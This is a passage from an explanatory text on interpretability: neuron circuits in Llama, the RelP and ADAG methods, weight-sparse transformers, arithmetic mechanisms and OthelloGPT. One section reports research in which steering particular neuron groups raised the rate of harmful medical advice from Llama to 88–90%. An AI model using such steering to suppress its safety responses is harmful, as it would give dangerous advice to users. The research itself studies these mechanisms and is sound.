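A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose the lead is 4 in the intact model, 0.5 with all neurons replaced, 3.3 with only the circuit working, and 1.2 with only the circuit replaced. Then faithfulness is $2.8/3.5 = 0.8$ and completeness is $0.7/3.5 = 0.2$.

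The second score is necessary because models can hold spare copies of the same information. If either of two sets of neurons can produce the answer alone, a circuit that contains only one set has a faithfulness of 1. But the model still answers correctly without that set, so completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit is missing neurons. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out neurons that push the model towards the wrong verb.

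### From integrated gradients to RelP

Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 neurons, so nobody can test every possible circuit. Arora and colleagues rank the neurons by an attribution score and keep the top ones. They first used a version of integrated gradients, the method behind the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues. Instead of starting from zero, it starts from the neuron's activation $v'$ on a matched sentence, such as "The parent" for "The parents", and moves to the actual activation $v$ in $n = 10$ steps:

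$$\text{IG}(v) = (v-v')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v'+\frac{k}{n}(v-v')}.$$

Each step needs its own backward pass, and the result is only an approximation. RelP, which Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time as Arora's team, needs one backward pass:

1. Run the model normally and record all the activations.
2. For the backward pass, treat three things as constants: the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in Swish.
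3. Halve the gradient wherever a gated neuron multiplies its two inputs.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by $v-v'$, or by $v$ if there is no matched sentence.

The gated neuron from the toy calculation shows why we have to halve the gradient. Its gate input was 2 and its other input was 1, so its activation was $0.88 \times 2 \times 1 \approx 1.76$, where 0.88 is the factor that RelP freezes. If we multiply each input by its gradient, both get a score of 1.76, and the scores add up to twice the activation. Halving the gradients gives each input a score of 0.88, so the scores add up to the activation. Without the halving, a contribution would double each time its path passed through a gated layer.

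RelP cannot detect effects that pass through the parts it freezes. Entropy neurons work mainly by changing the divisor in the normalisation, and neuron 3594 in GPT-2 medium changes which tokens an attention head attends to. RelP would miss most of what either does.

RelP's advantage over simpler methods also seems to depend on the kind of unit. Arora and colleagues tested it on a public benchmark for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers. The score measures how far circuits of different sizes are from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as a method that uses ordinary gradients.

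### Subject-verb agreement

The main test used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences for choosing neurons and 40 held-out pairs for testing the circuit in each:

| Template | Example | Right verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | "are" |
| Inside a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | "like" |
| After a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | "does" |
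| After a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | "have" |

With integrated gradients, neurons had the hundredfold advantage over entries of the MLP's output, but neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With RelP, the two were about the same size, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. That count includes a neuron once for each position where it is used, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. Neuron circuits were also smaller than circuits of the other units when the researchers chose the units without matched sentences. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons did about as well as SAE features.

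The examples that activate the neurons most strongly give some idea of how their roles differ. In the template with a prepositional phrase, the high-scoring neurons at the subject and the preposition are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, they are mostly in the final layers and relate to the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 fires before forms of "to be". This fits a simple account in which the first group marks the subject's number, attention carries it past "cars", and the second group favours the matching verb.

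However, the test scores do not establish this account. The held-out sentences use the same templates, and every plural subject in the published examples ends in "s", so a circuit that detected the final "s" would score just as well. As with BERT's plural neuron, subjects like "children" would make a better test. The layer 17 neuron also fires on a Russian plural without a final "s", which is evidence against the simpler explanation for that neuron, but the researchers did not test it separately.

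A circuit also needs connections. Arora and colleagues multiply a source neuron's activation by the gradient of the target neuron's activation to get its contribution $R_{s \to t}$. If the target has activation $v_t$ and score $R_t$, the connection carries

$$\text{Flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{R_{s\to t}}{v_t}\,R_t.$$

If a source supplies 1 of a target's activation of 4, and the target's score is 2, the flow is a quarter of 2, or 0.5. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of over 0.8. So even when a task needs few neurons, there can be far too many connections between them for a person to read.

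### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Questions that take two steps to answer show more clearly how neurons combine. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used learned features to find evidence of the two steps in a Claude model. Arora and colleagues used 50 questions of this form to look for the steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions.

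They added up the five highest logits at the end of the prompt and kept each neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the total. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because these turned up in every dataset and at many positions. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. From these they selected 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

- "Capital" has six neurons, including one that responds in several languages and one for Washington, D.C.
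- "State" has six, including one for statehood.
- "Dallas" has two, one mainly for Houston and the other for various places in Texas.
- "Texas" has two.
- "Say a capital" has four, all with "capital" in their descriptions.
- "Say Austin" has three, including one for words ending in "un".

The researchers then multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still went from a state to its capital, but it named the capital of another state. This is hard to explain if the model only associates Dallas with Austin.

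They tested one "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. At some of these values, the model's top answer changed from the capital to the state on most questions. For Dallas, this means answering "Texas" instead of "Austin". This intervention interferes with the second step but keeps the state, so it complements the other one, which changed only the state.

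The grouping is less convincing than these results. Arora and colleagues find it striking that their six groups match the categories of Lindsey and colleagues, but they already knew those categories and chose the neurons by their descriptions. With 257 neurons to choose from, they could probably have found a few to fit most of the categories. The other 234 neurons also had high scores, and the circuit diagram does not show what they do. The "Dallas" group contains no neuron described as specific to Dallas, and "Austin" does not end in "un".

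The choice of steering strength is another weakness. The researchers picked one multiplier for each group, and multiplying by −4 reverses an activation's sign and makes it four times as large, which may take it far outside its normal range. They report no comparison with random groups of neurons that change the residual stream by the same amount. The missing comparison matters less for the "Texas" group, because steering a random group would be unlikely to produce another state's capital.

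The table compares the groups with the four requirements for a building block.

| Group | Concept beyond the word | Used as described | New content | Combines with other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | partly, one neuron is multilingual | partly, top answer changes | not shown | not shown separately |
| State | partly, one neuron is multilingual | no, top answer unchanged | not shown | not shown |
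| Dallas | unclear, its neurons cover other places | partly, top answer changes | not shown | not shown separately |
| Texas | unclear | yes | not shown | yes, with the step to a capital |
| Say a capital | unclear | yes | yes, one neuron on most questions | yes, with the state |
| Say Austin | no evidence | partly, top answer changes | not shown | not shown separately |

"Say a capital" comes closest, but all 50 questions contain the word "capital". To test the first requirement, the researchers could ask the model where the governor of the state containing Dallas works, and then ask for the largest city in that state. If the neuron represents capitals and not cities in general, it should be active only on the first question.

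Not every relation seems to have a neuron like this. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the opposites of six words, such as "hot" and "small", in nine languages. They found neurons for the language, for the word's meaning and for the property it describes, such as temperature, but none that was active for opposites in general. The neurons for meanings were in the early and middle layers, the neurons for properties were only in the middle layers, and the neurons for languages were most common in the final layers. The model may represent the relation in a set of neurons or in attention, which this search would have missed.

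### Neurons or learned features

Bricken and colleagues argue that features are better units than neurons. In a small model, they found separate features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. They could not see most of these properties in any single neuron's activations. If a concept is a direction across many neurons, a neuron circuit splits it into pieces that make sense only together.

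Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders, which, unlike SAEs, learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder has a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active, so researchers can follow a computation through the MLP layer without using the original neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

Arora and colleagues object to such units for several reasons, one being that learned features reproduce the model's activations imperfectly and the remaining error has no interpretation. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* gives an idea of how large this error can be. Its best cross-layer transcoder reached 59% token accuracy, in line with earlier results. If this is the share of tokens on which the copy built from the transcoder and the original model make the same top prediction,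 they disagree on about two in five.

Features are also prone to splitting and absorption. In splitting, one concept becomes several narrower features, so "capital cities" might turn into separate features for state capitals and national capitals. In absorption, a general feature stops firing where a more specific one fires instead. A feature for cities in Texas might not fire on "Austin" because Austin has its own feature, and someone who trusted the general feature's description would wrongly expect it to. Learning features also takes extra compute, especially for researchers who want to follow a model through its training.

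The way units were counted in the agreement test probably favoured the SAEs. A circuit could include an SAE's error as a single unit, even though that error contains everything the SAE failed to explain. Neurons have no such error, which makes it more notable that they matched the SAEs.

But supporters of learned features can reasonably reply that the agreement test compared numbers of units, and a small circuit can still be hard to understand if its neurons are polysemantic. The test also left out transcoders, and the only comparison that includes them is the one of hand-made groups. Agreement also comes up in a large share of English sentences, so a model can dedicate neurons to it. According to the superposition hypothesis, rare concepts are the most likely to share neurons, and the test provides little evidence about those. On the other hand, the sanity checks by Heap and colleagues and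 by Korznikov and colleagues show that good descriptions of learned features are also weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

Neither side has shown that its unit is the right one in general. Arora and colleagues make the more modest claim that new methods for learning features should be compared with neurons, and their results justify it.

*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger unit, a pattern of activity across many neurons that recurs whenever a concept appears. One of its methods averages the network's hidden state over all occurrences of a word such as "cheese" and keeps the entries that stay close to their average. The averages of these entries form the pattern, and the method counts the concept as present whenever the entries are again close enough to it. In a small recurrent network trained on sequences of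 letters, replacing the hidden state with the pattern for another letter changed the next prediction as expected. However, the method would also keep an entry that never changes, so a pattern may contain many entries unrelated to the concept. And because the pattern is found from occurrences of one word, it may represent the word rather than the concept.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

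The weakest step in the Dallas study was choosing and grouping the neurons by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, automates that step. For each neuron in a circuit, it computes how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. These two lists replace the usual evidence, the neuron's strongest examples and the words it promotes, which covers only the token where the neuron fires and its direct effect there.

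This matters because neurons often depend on more distant words. The team took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their strongest activations back to the preceding text. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. The first-layer neuron that contributed most to the model's next-token output was at an earlier position more than half the time.

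To compare two neurons, the system computes the cosine similarity of their input lists, $a$, and of their output lists, $c$, and sets negative values to zero. It combines them as $2ac/(a+c)$, averages the result over the prompts where both neurons appear, and groups neurons with high similarity. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with $a = 0.9$, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Then $c$ is 0, so their similarity is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.45. With 64 groups, no pair of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every answer, compared with about 10% of pairs for a standard clustering method.

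The groups still overlap a good deal. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and around 0 means overlapping ones. The team also chose the number of groups by hand.

A language model then described the groups. To test this step, the team compared its descriptions with a human expert's for eight groups from the Dallas circuit. Following the method of Bills and colleagues, they had a language model predict the measured values from each description. For input, the predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.78 using the expert's descriptions and 0.77 using the model's. For output, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.81. But each of the model's descriptions was the best of 20, chosen by the same score, so some of its advantage on output is due to luck.

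The system found similar steps in the Dallas question without anyone selecting neurons for their descriptions. The intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled as the first token of a capital city made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. "Oklahoma" may be the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of the neighbouring state. Zeroing most other groups had little effect. These results are stronger than those of the first study because zeroing leaves no multiplier to choose, but neither study compared its groups with random ones. "Austin" remained the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, so some other part of the model must also connect Dallas with Austin.

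Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt in which a hurried user complains about Llama's "ridiculous" advice and asks about leftover pills. Without steering, 28% of Llama's answers gave harmful medical advice. The system divided the neurons involved into 20 groups, and the team steered each group and generated 50 answers. The table shows four of the groups.

| Automatic label | Harmful when zeroed | Harmful when doubled |
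|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its label suggests, although 21% of the answers were incoherent when the team zeroed it, compared with 5% normally. The last two labels are misleading. Removing the "safety deflection" group produced no harmful advice, although its label implies there should be more, and removing the "unsafe framing" group doubled the rate of harmful advice. The team discovered this only by removing the groups, because across 150 versions of the prompt, both groups' contributions had correlated with harmful answers in the direction their labels imply. The two most effective groups also respond to single words, "pills" and "ridiculous", and the team did not test them on other wordings of the same ideas.

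### Models with readable circuits by design

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models whose own neurons would be easier to read, because they worried that circuits made of learned features partly reflect the features researchers chose. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many units.

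They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When they ablated the circuits instead, performance on the tasks collapsed.

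The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and 9 connections, counting the parts of attention and the entries of the stream. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which selects the matching mark at the end. The circuit is a clear example of the fourth requirement because neither neuron could do the task alone.

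The researchers used their description of a circuit for closing lists to predict the model's errors. The circuit detects nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among 10 tokens and a flat list has one, so the averages are 0.2 and 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without new brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the circuit should treat it as flat. The full model made this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment also made the model close a flat list as if it were nested. Predicting such errors is much stronger evidence for a description than matching examples of normal behaviour.

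The researchers picked these circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The circuits for harder tasks still contain units with several roles. The diagram for closing lists also leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons with 1,217 connections to the rest of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This difference makes sparse models useful for developing methods, but it also suggests that those methods may fail on the models people use.

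The main obstacle to replacing ordinary models with sparse ones is the compute they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of similar ability, and they do not expect sparse models to match the best models. They therefore also tried to explain an ordinary model with a sparse one, which they trained together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing four-layer model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both signals were hand-picked and the model was very small, so it is unknown whether bridges could explain a model like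 Llama.

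## Arithmetic, Othello and generated scenes: tasks with a known solution

For a sum, a board game or a picture drawn by a program, researchers know a correct procedure and can work out beforehand what the neurons would have to compute if the model followed it. They can then check whether the neurons follow the procedure, approximate it, or rely on surface patterns that usually give the same answer. They have no correct procedure to compare their circuit with when they trace how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas.

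Such tasks are also easier to study than ordinary text. A program can generate and label the inputs, so people don't have to judge whether a concept is present. There are only 90,601 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300, so researchers can record a neuron's activation on every pair instead of describing the neuron from its strongest examples. A model may still rely on surface patterns instead of doing the calculation. The last digit may be enough to answer a multiple-choice multiplication question, just as the word "nobody" was enough for a text model to predict a contradiction.

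### Which neurons matter for a sum

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models calculate by a general procedure or from memory. They tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J 6B on bare addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division prompts, such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 has a single token for every number below 1,000, so it has to produce the whole answer at once rather than digit by digit.

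The main analysis, on Llama 3 8B, has five steps:

1. Run a sum, replace the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measure how far the probabilities of the two answers move.
2. Do the same for single neurons in the later MLP layers, and keep the 200 with the largest effect in each layer.
3. Plot each neuron's activation at the equals sign for every pair of numbers, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other.
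4. Compare the plots with a list of patterns that the researchers had noticed by eye.
5. Set the neurons that match a pattern to zero, and test the model on sums that fit the pattern and sums that don't.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Six heads were enough for every operation except multiplication, which needed 20. The MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. Linear probes could read the answer reliably only at the equals sign, from layer 16 onwards. The model still calculated correctly when the researchers kept 200 neurons in each of these layers (about 1.5% of the total), or 3,200 for each operation, and held the others at their average values. The sets for two operations shared about 70% of their neurons on average (an IoU of 0.54).

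The plots make the patterns easy to see. All the additions that come to 250 lie on one diagonal line, so a neuron for results around 250 produces a diagonal band. A neuron for the first number's remainder produces parallel stripes. The researchers sorted the patterns into five kinds:

| Kind of pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | one of the numbers leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
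| Digits | the result of an addition has 6 as its tens digit |
| Equal numbers | a number minus itself, where the neuron promotes "0" |
| Several results | a division comes to 4, 5 or 7 |

Neurons that respond to the result of a calculation often promote matching answers through their output weights. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't, and Nikankin and colleagues suggest that later neurons use the output of these one-number neurons.

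To match a neuron with a pattern, the researchers counted the sums that fit the pattern, took the same number of sums on which the neuron was most active, and measured the overlap between the two sets. If the pattern concerned the result, they first multiplied each activation by how strongly the neuron's output weights promote the right answer. An overlap of 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one pattern.

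That figure is easier to reach than it sounds. Half of the sums have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap with that pattern by about 50%. The search also compared each neuron with many ranges, remainders and digit patterns. Running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights would give a baseline.

The ablations are better evidence. Zeroing all the neurons for a pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy on other sums usually fell less. In a second experiment, the researchers took a single sum and zeroed the neurons that best matched the patterns it fits. Accuracy fell much more than when they zeroed the same number of neurons for patterns the sum doesn't fit. Neurons for other patterns are a stricter control than random neurons, because they also matter for arithmetic.

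### How partial rules add up to an answer

No single pattern gives the answer to 226 − 68, but several together can. One of Llama's neurons responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Suppose the model also has a neuron for results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, one for even results, and one for results with 5 as their tens digit. Each adds 5 to the logit of every number that fits its rule:

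| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | Remainder 3 | Even | Tens digit 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 168 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 153 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 156 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 258 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 161 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The range alone leaves 31 candidates, the first three rules together leave 158, 168 and 178, and all four leave only 158. If the only possible outputs are the numbers from 0 to 999 and nothing else affects their logits, 158 gets a probability of about 0.90, even though 16 other numbers fit three of the four rules.

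If we ablate the tens-digit neuron, 158 ties with 168 and 178, and the probability of 158 falls to about 0.26. But if the model also has a neuron for results between 155 and 165, 158 stays ahead. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why zeroing all of a pattern's neurons did not hurt performance more: neurons overlap in this way, and they do not fire on some of the sums that fit their pattern.

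The model's mistakes on sums seem to come from rules that contribute too weakly, not from missing rules. In a comparison of 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones matched the patterns of more neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the logit of the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics", and found no sign that it replaces an earlier one during training. They examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 onward, the earliest point at which it did well on arithmetic. Neurons that had the same pattern in the final model accounted for an average of 79% of the pattern neurons' total contribution at each checkpoint. Zeroing 25 neurons per layer that matched a sum's patterns brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. But even the final Pythia model got only 30% of these additions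 and 4% of the subtractions right, so its results are weaker evidence of how a competent model calculates.

### Adding with dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models add by a definite procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. In GPT-J, they recorded the residual stream after the first layer for each number from 0 to 360 and looked for regularities. Some parts of the representation repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, another part rose almost steadily with the number. They modelled the stream for a number $a$ as

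$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair of cosine and sine gives the position of a hand on a dial that goes round once every $T$ numbers. Together with the steady rise, the turning hand traces a helix.

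On such dials, adding numbers means adding angles. With a period of 10, 47 is at the same place as 7, or 252°, and 38 is at the same place as 8, or 288°. The angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, so the hand points to 5. On the dial with a period of 100, the angles are 169.2° and 136.8°, which add up to 306°, or 85. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this dial, so a small error could turn 85 into 84 or 86. They are 36° apart on the dial with a period of 10, which can therefore correct the last digit. All four dials repeat every 100 numbers, so the model needs the steadily rising part to distinguish 85 from 185.

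To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the stream at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. In the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real stream. Principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing data, raised it by 6.13 with the same number of dimensions, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

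Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts with only 4,587 neurons working, about 1% of the total, and the rest held at their averages. They described the input to each of these neurons, before the nonlinearity, as a combination of straight lines and cosines in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly read the two separate numbers and help build the representation of their sum. Those from layer 19 onwards mainly read the sum and promote the answer.

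Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the numbers and a helix for the answer. A model could get from one to the other by combining the angles with the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, but they could not isolate this calculation in the network, so the dial procedure remains plausible but unobserved. The representation of the sum also fitted Llama less well than the other two models, and they suggest that its gated neurons may be the reason.

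### Adding digit by digit

A third account groups neurons by which digit of the answer they help produce. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for these groups using three-digit additions and subtractions without carrying. They scored each neuron by how well its activation separates sums with different digits in one position. For example, 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 both have 7 + 1 in the units, so a neuron for the units should respond to them similarly.

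They then swapped each group's activations between sums. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. Copying the activations of the units neurons from the second sum into the first should give 573, which has the first two digits of 578 and the last digit of 773. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model switched from its original answer to the predicted one.

| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
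|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

Each model has a single token for every number in these sums, so the division into digits doesn't come from the tokenizer. The prediction is also specific, because a swap that merely disrupted the calculation would rarely change one digit and leave the other two alone. However, the figures come from the best of seven cut-offs for choosing the neurons, so they are somewhat optimistic. The swaps also made unpredicted answers more likely. For additions in Llama 3 8B, swapping the units neurons lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. The predicted answer gained 31 of these, and about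 30 went to numbers that no mixture of the two answers' digits would give.

The groups are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, they contain an average of 60% of the neurons in each layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found that 200 neurons per layer were enough. This is probably because Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons for the information they carry, not for their effect on the answer. That may also explain why they found little overlap between addition and subtraction, which shared 9% to 20% of their top 100 neurons. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues selected by their effects overlapped much more.

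The results were different for Gemma 2 9B. It has a separate token for each digit, so at the equals sign it only has to produce the first digit of the answer. The search found a very large group for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that shrank in the final layers, and none for the units. The way a tokenizer splits numbers therefore changes what the neurons have to do, and a description of Llama's arithmetic may not apply to Gemma's.

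### Do the three accounts conflict?

The three accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each describes a different level of the model. The dials describe how the residual stream represents numbers, the heuristics describe what single neurons respond to, and the digit groups describe which part of the answer the neurons affect. A neuron that fires for results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 could fit all three accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe its input as a cosine with a period of 5, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a remainder pattern, and Baeumel and colleagues might find it in the units group, since those results end in 3 or 8.

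Baeumel and colleagues checked a small number of neurons for this kind of agreement. In the units group they found a neuron for even results, and in the hundreds group they found one for results from 900 to 999. They also describe earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of a sum along one path and works out its last digit along another.

Some differences remain. One of Llama's subtraction neurons responds to results divisible by 8, which doesn't fit any of the four periods. The studies also tested different problems. GPT-J got 80.5% of additions right when the numbers were below 100 and the prompt included instructions, but 23% with bare prompts and numbers up to 300, so the studies may have captured different behaviour even in the same model.

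Sums that carry might show whether a model adds with dials or with separate digits. Baeumel and colleagues copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units carry 1 to the tens, into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the units neurons seem to supply the digit 2 without the carry. With dials, if the hand with a period of 100 still pointed to 78 while the faster hands pointed to numbers ending in 2, the answer should tend towards 582, because 82 is closer to 78 than 72 is. The result favours separate digits only weakly, because the evidence for dials comes from numbers below 100. Repeating the swap with two-digit numbers would be a fairer test.

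### A model that has only seen lists of moves

An arithmetic prompt contains everything the model needs, but to find the legal moves in the board game Othello, the model first has to work out the colour of every disc. Players take turns placing a disc on an 8×8 board so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, but the prompt is a list of moves, which shows only where each player placed a disc.

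Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves without telling it anything about the board or the rules. They chose Othello because it has far too many possible games to memorise. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes two Othello datasets, one of 132,588 championship games and one of about 23.8 million synthetic games. The best-studied version of the model, OthelloGPT, learned from random legal moves and predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy.

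According to the summary in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time in the deeper layers. This suggested that OthelloGPT represents the board in a complicated way. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found a simpler explanation: the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for this distinction were over 99% accurate from the fifth layer onwards. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's, so no single direction stands for black throughout a game.

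The model uses this board to predict moves. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) changed the activations along the probes' directions and could almost always make the model predict only moves that were legal on the altered board. However, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh et al., 2023) found that although a single-layer model also represents the board linearly, only deeper models use the board to choose moves.

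### Local rules for the board and for legal moves

The probes don't show how OthelloGPT computes the board. A game can last 60 moves, and the discs that each move flips depend on earlier flips, so the model's eight layers are too few to replay a whole game by updating the board one move at a time. But the model can reuse some of what it computed at earlier moves. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a position in which an SAE feature in the third layer represented the state of six squares, using information that attention had gathered from three different moves.

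Neurons contribute more local rules. Singh and colleagues build on earlier work that found a neuron in the second layer with roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right because discs in that row are likely to have been trapped. But it doesn't depend on whose discs they are, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the model will have to correct it.

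Singh and colleagues tried to find such rules automatically. They recorded the state of every square, the last move and the discs it had flipped, then trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from this information. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, in this case up to four. The researchers could read rules off the branches that led to high activations, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which are the conditions that make C0 a legal move along that diagonal.

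In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of the other neurons may follow rules that are too long to check with four questions. For example, a line of three trapped discs involves five squares. Simpler methods, including a linear one limited to a few squares, did worse than the trees.

In a more demanding test than scoring descriptions, the researchers replaced the neurons that the trees predicted well with the trees' predictions, across several layers at once. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they replaced the same neurons with zeros or averages, its performance dropped sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

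They also tested whether each rule has its own effect. For every square, they chose two patterns that make it a legal move, such as a diagonal and a row. They zeroed the neurons for the first pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the second was. The results below are for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4.

| Effect on the square's probability | Legal by the neurons' own pattern | Legal by the other pattern |
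|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below a tenth of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below a hundredth of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

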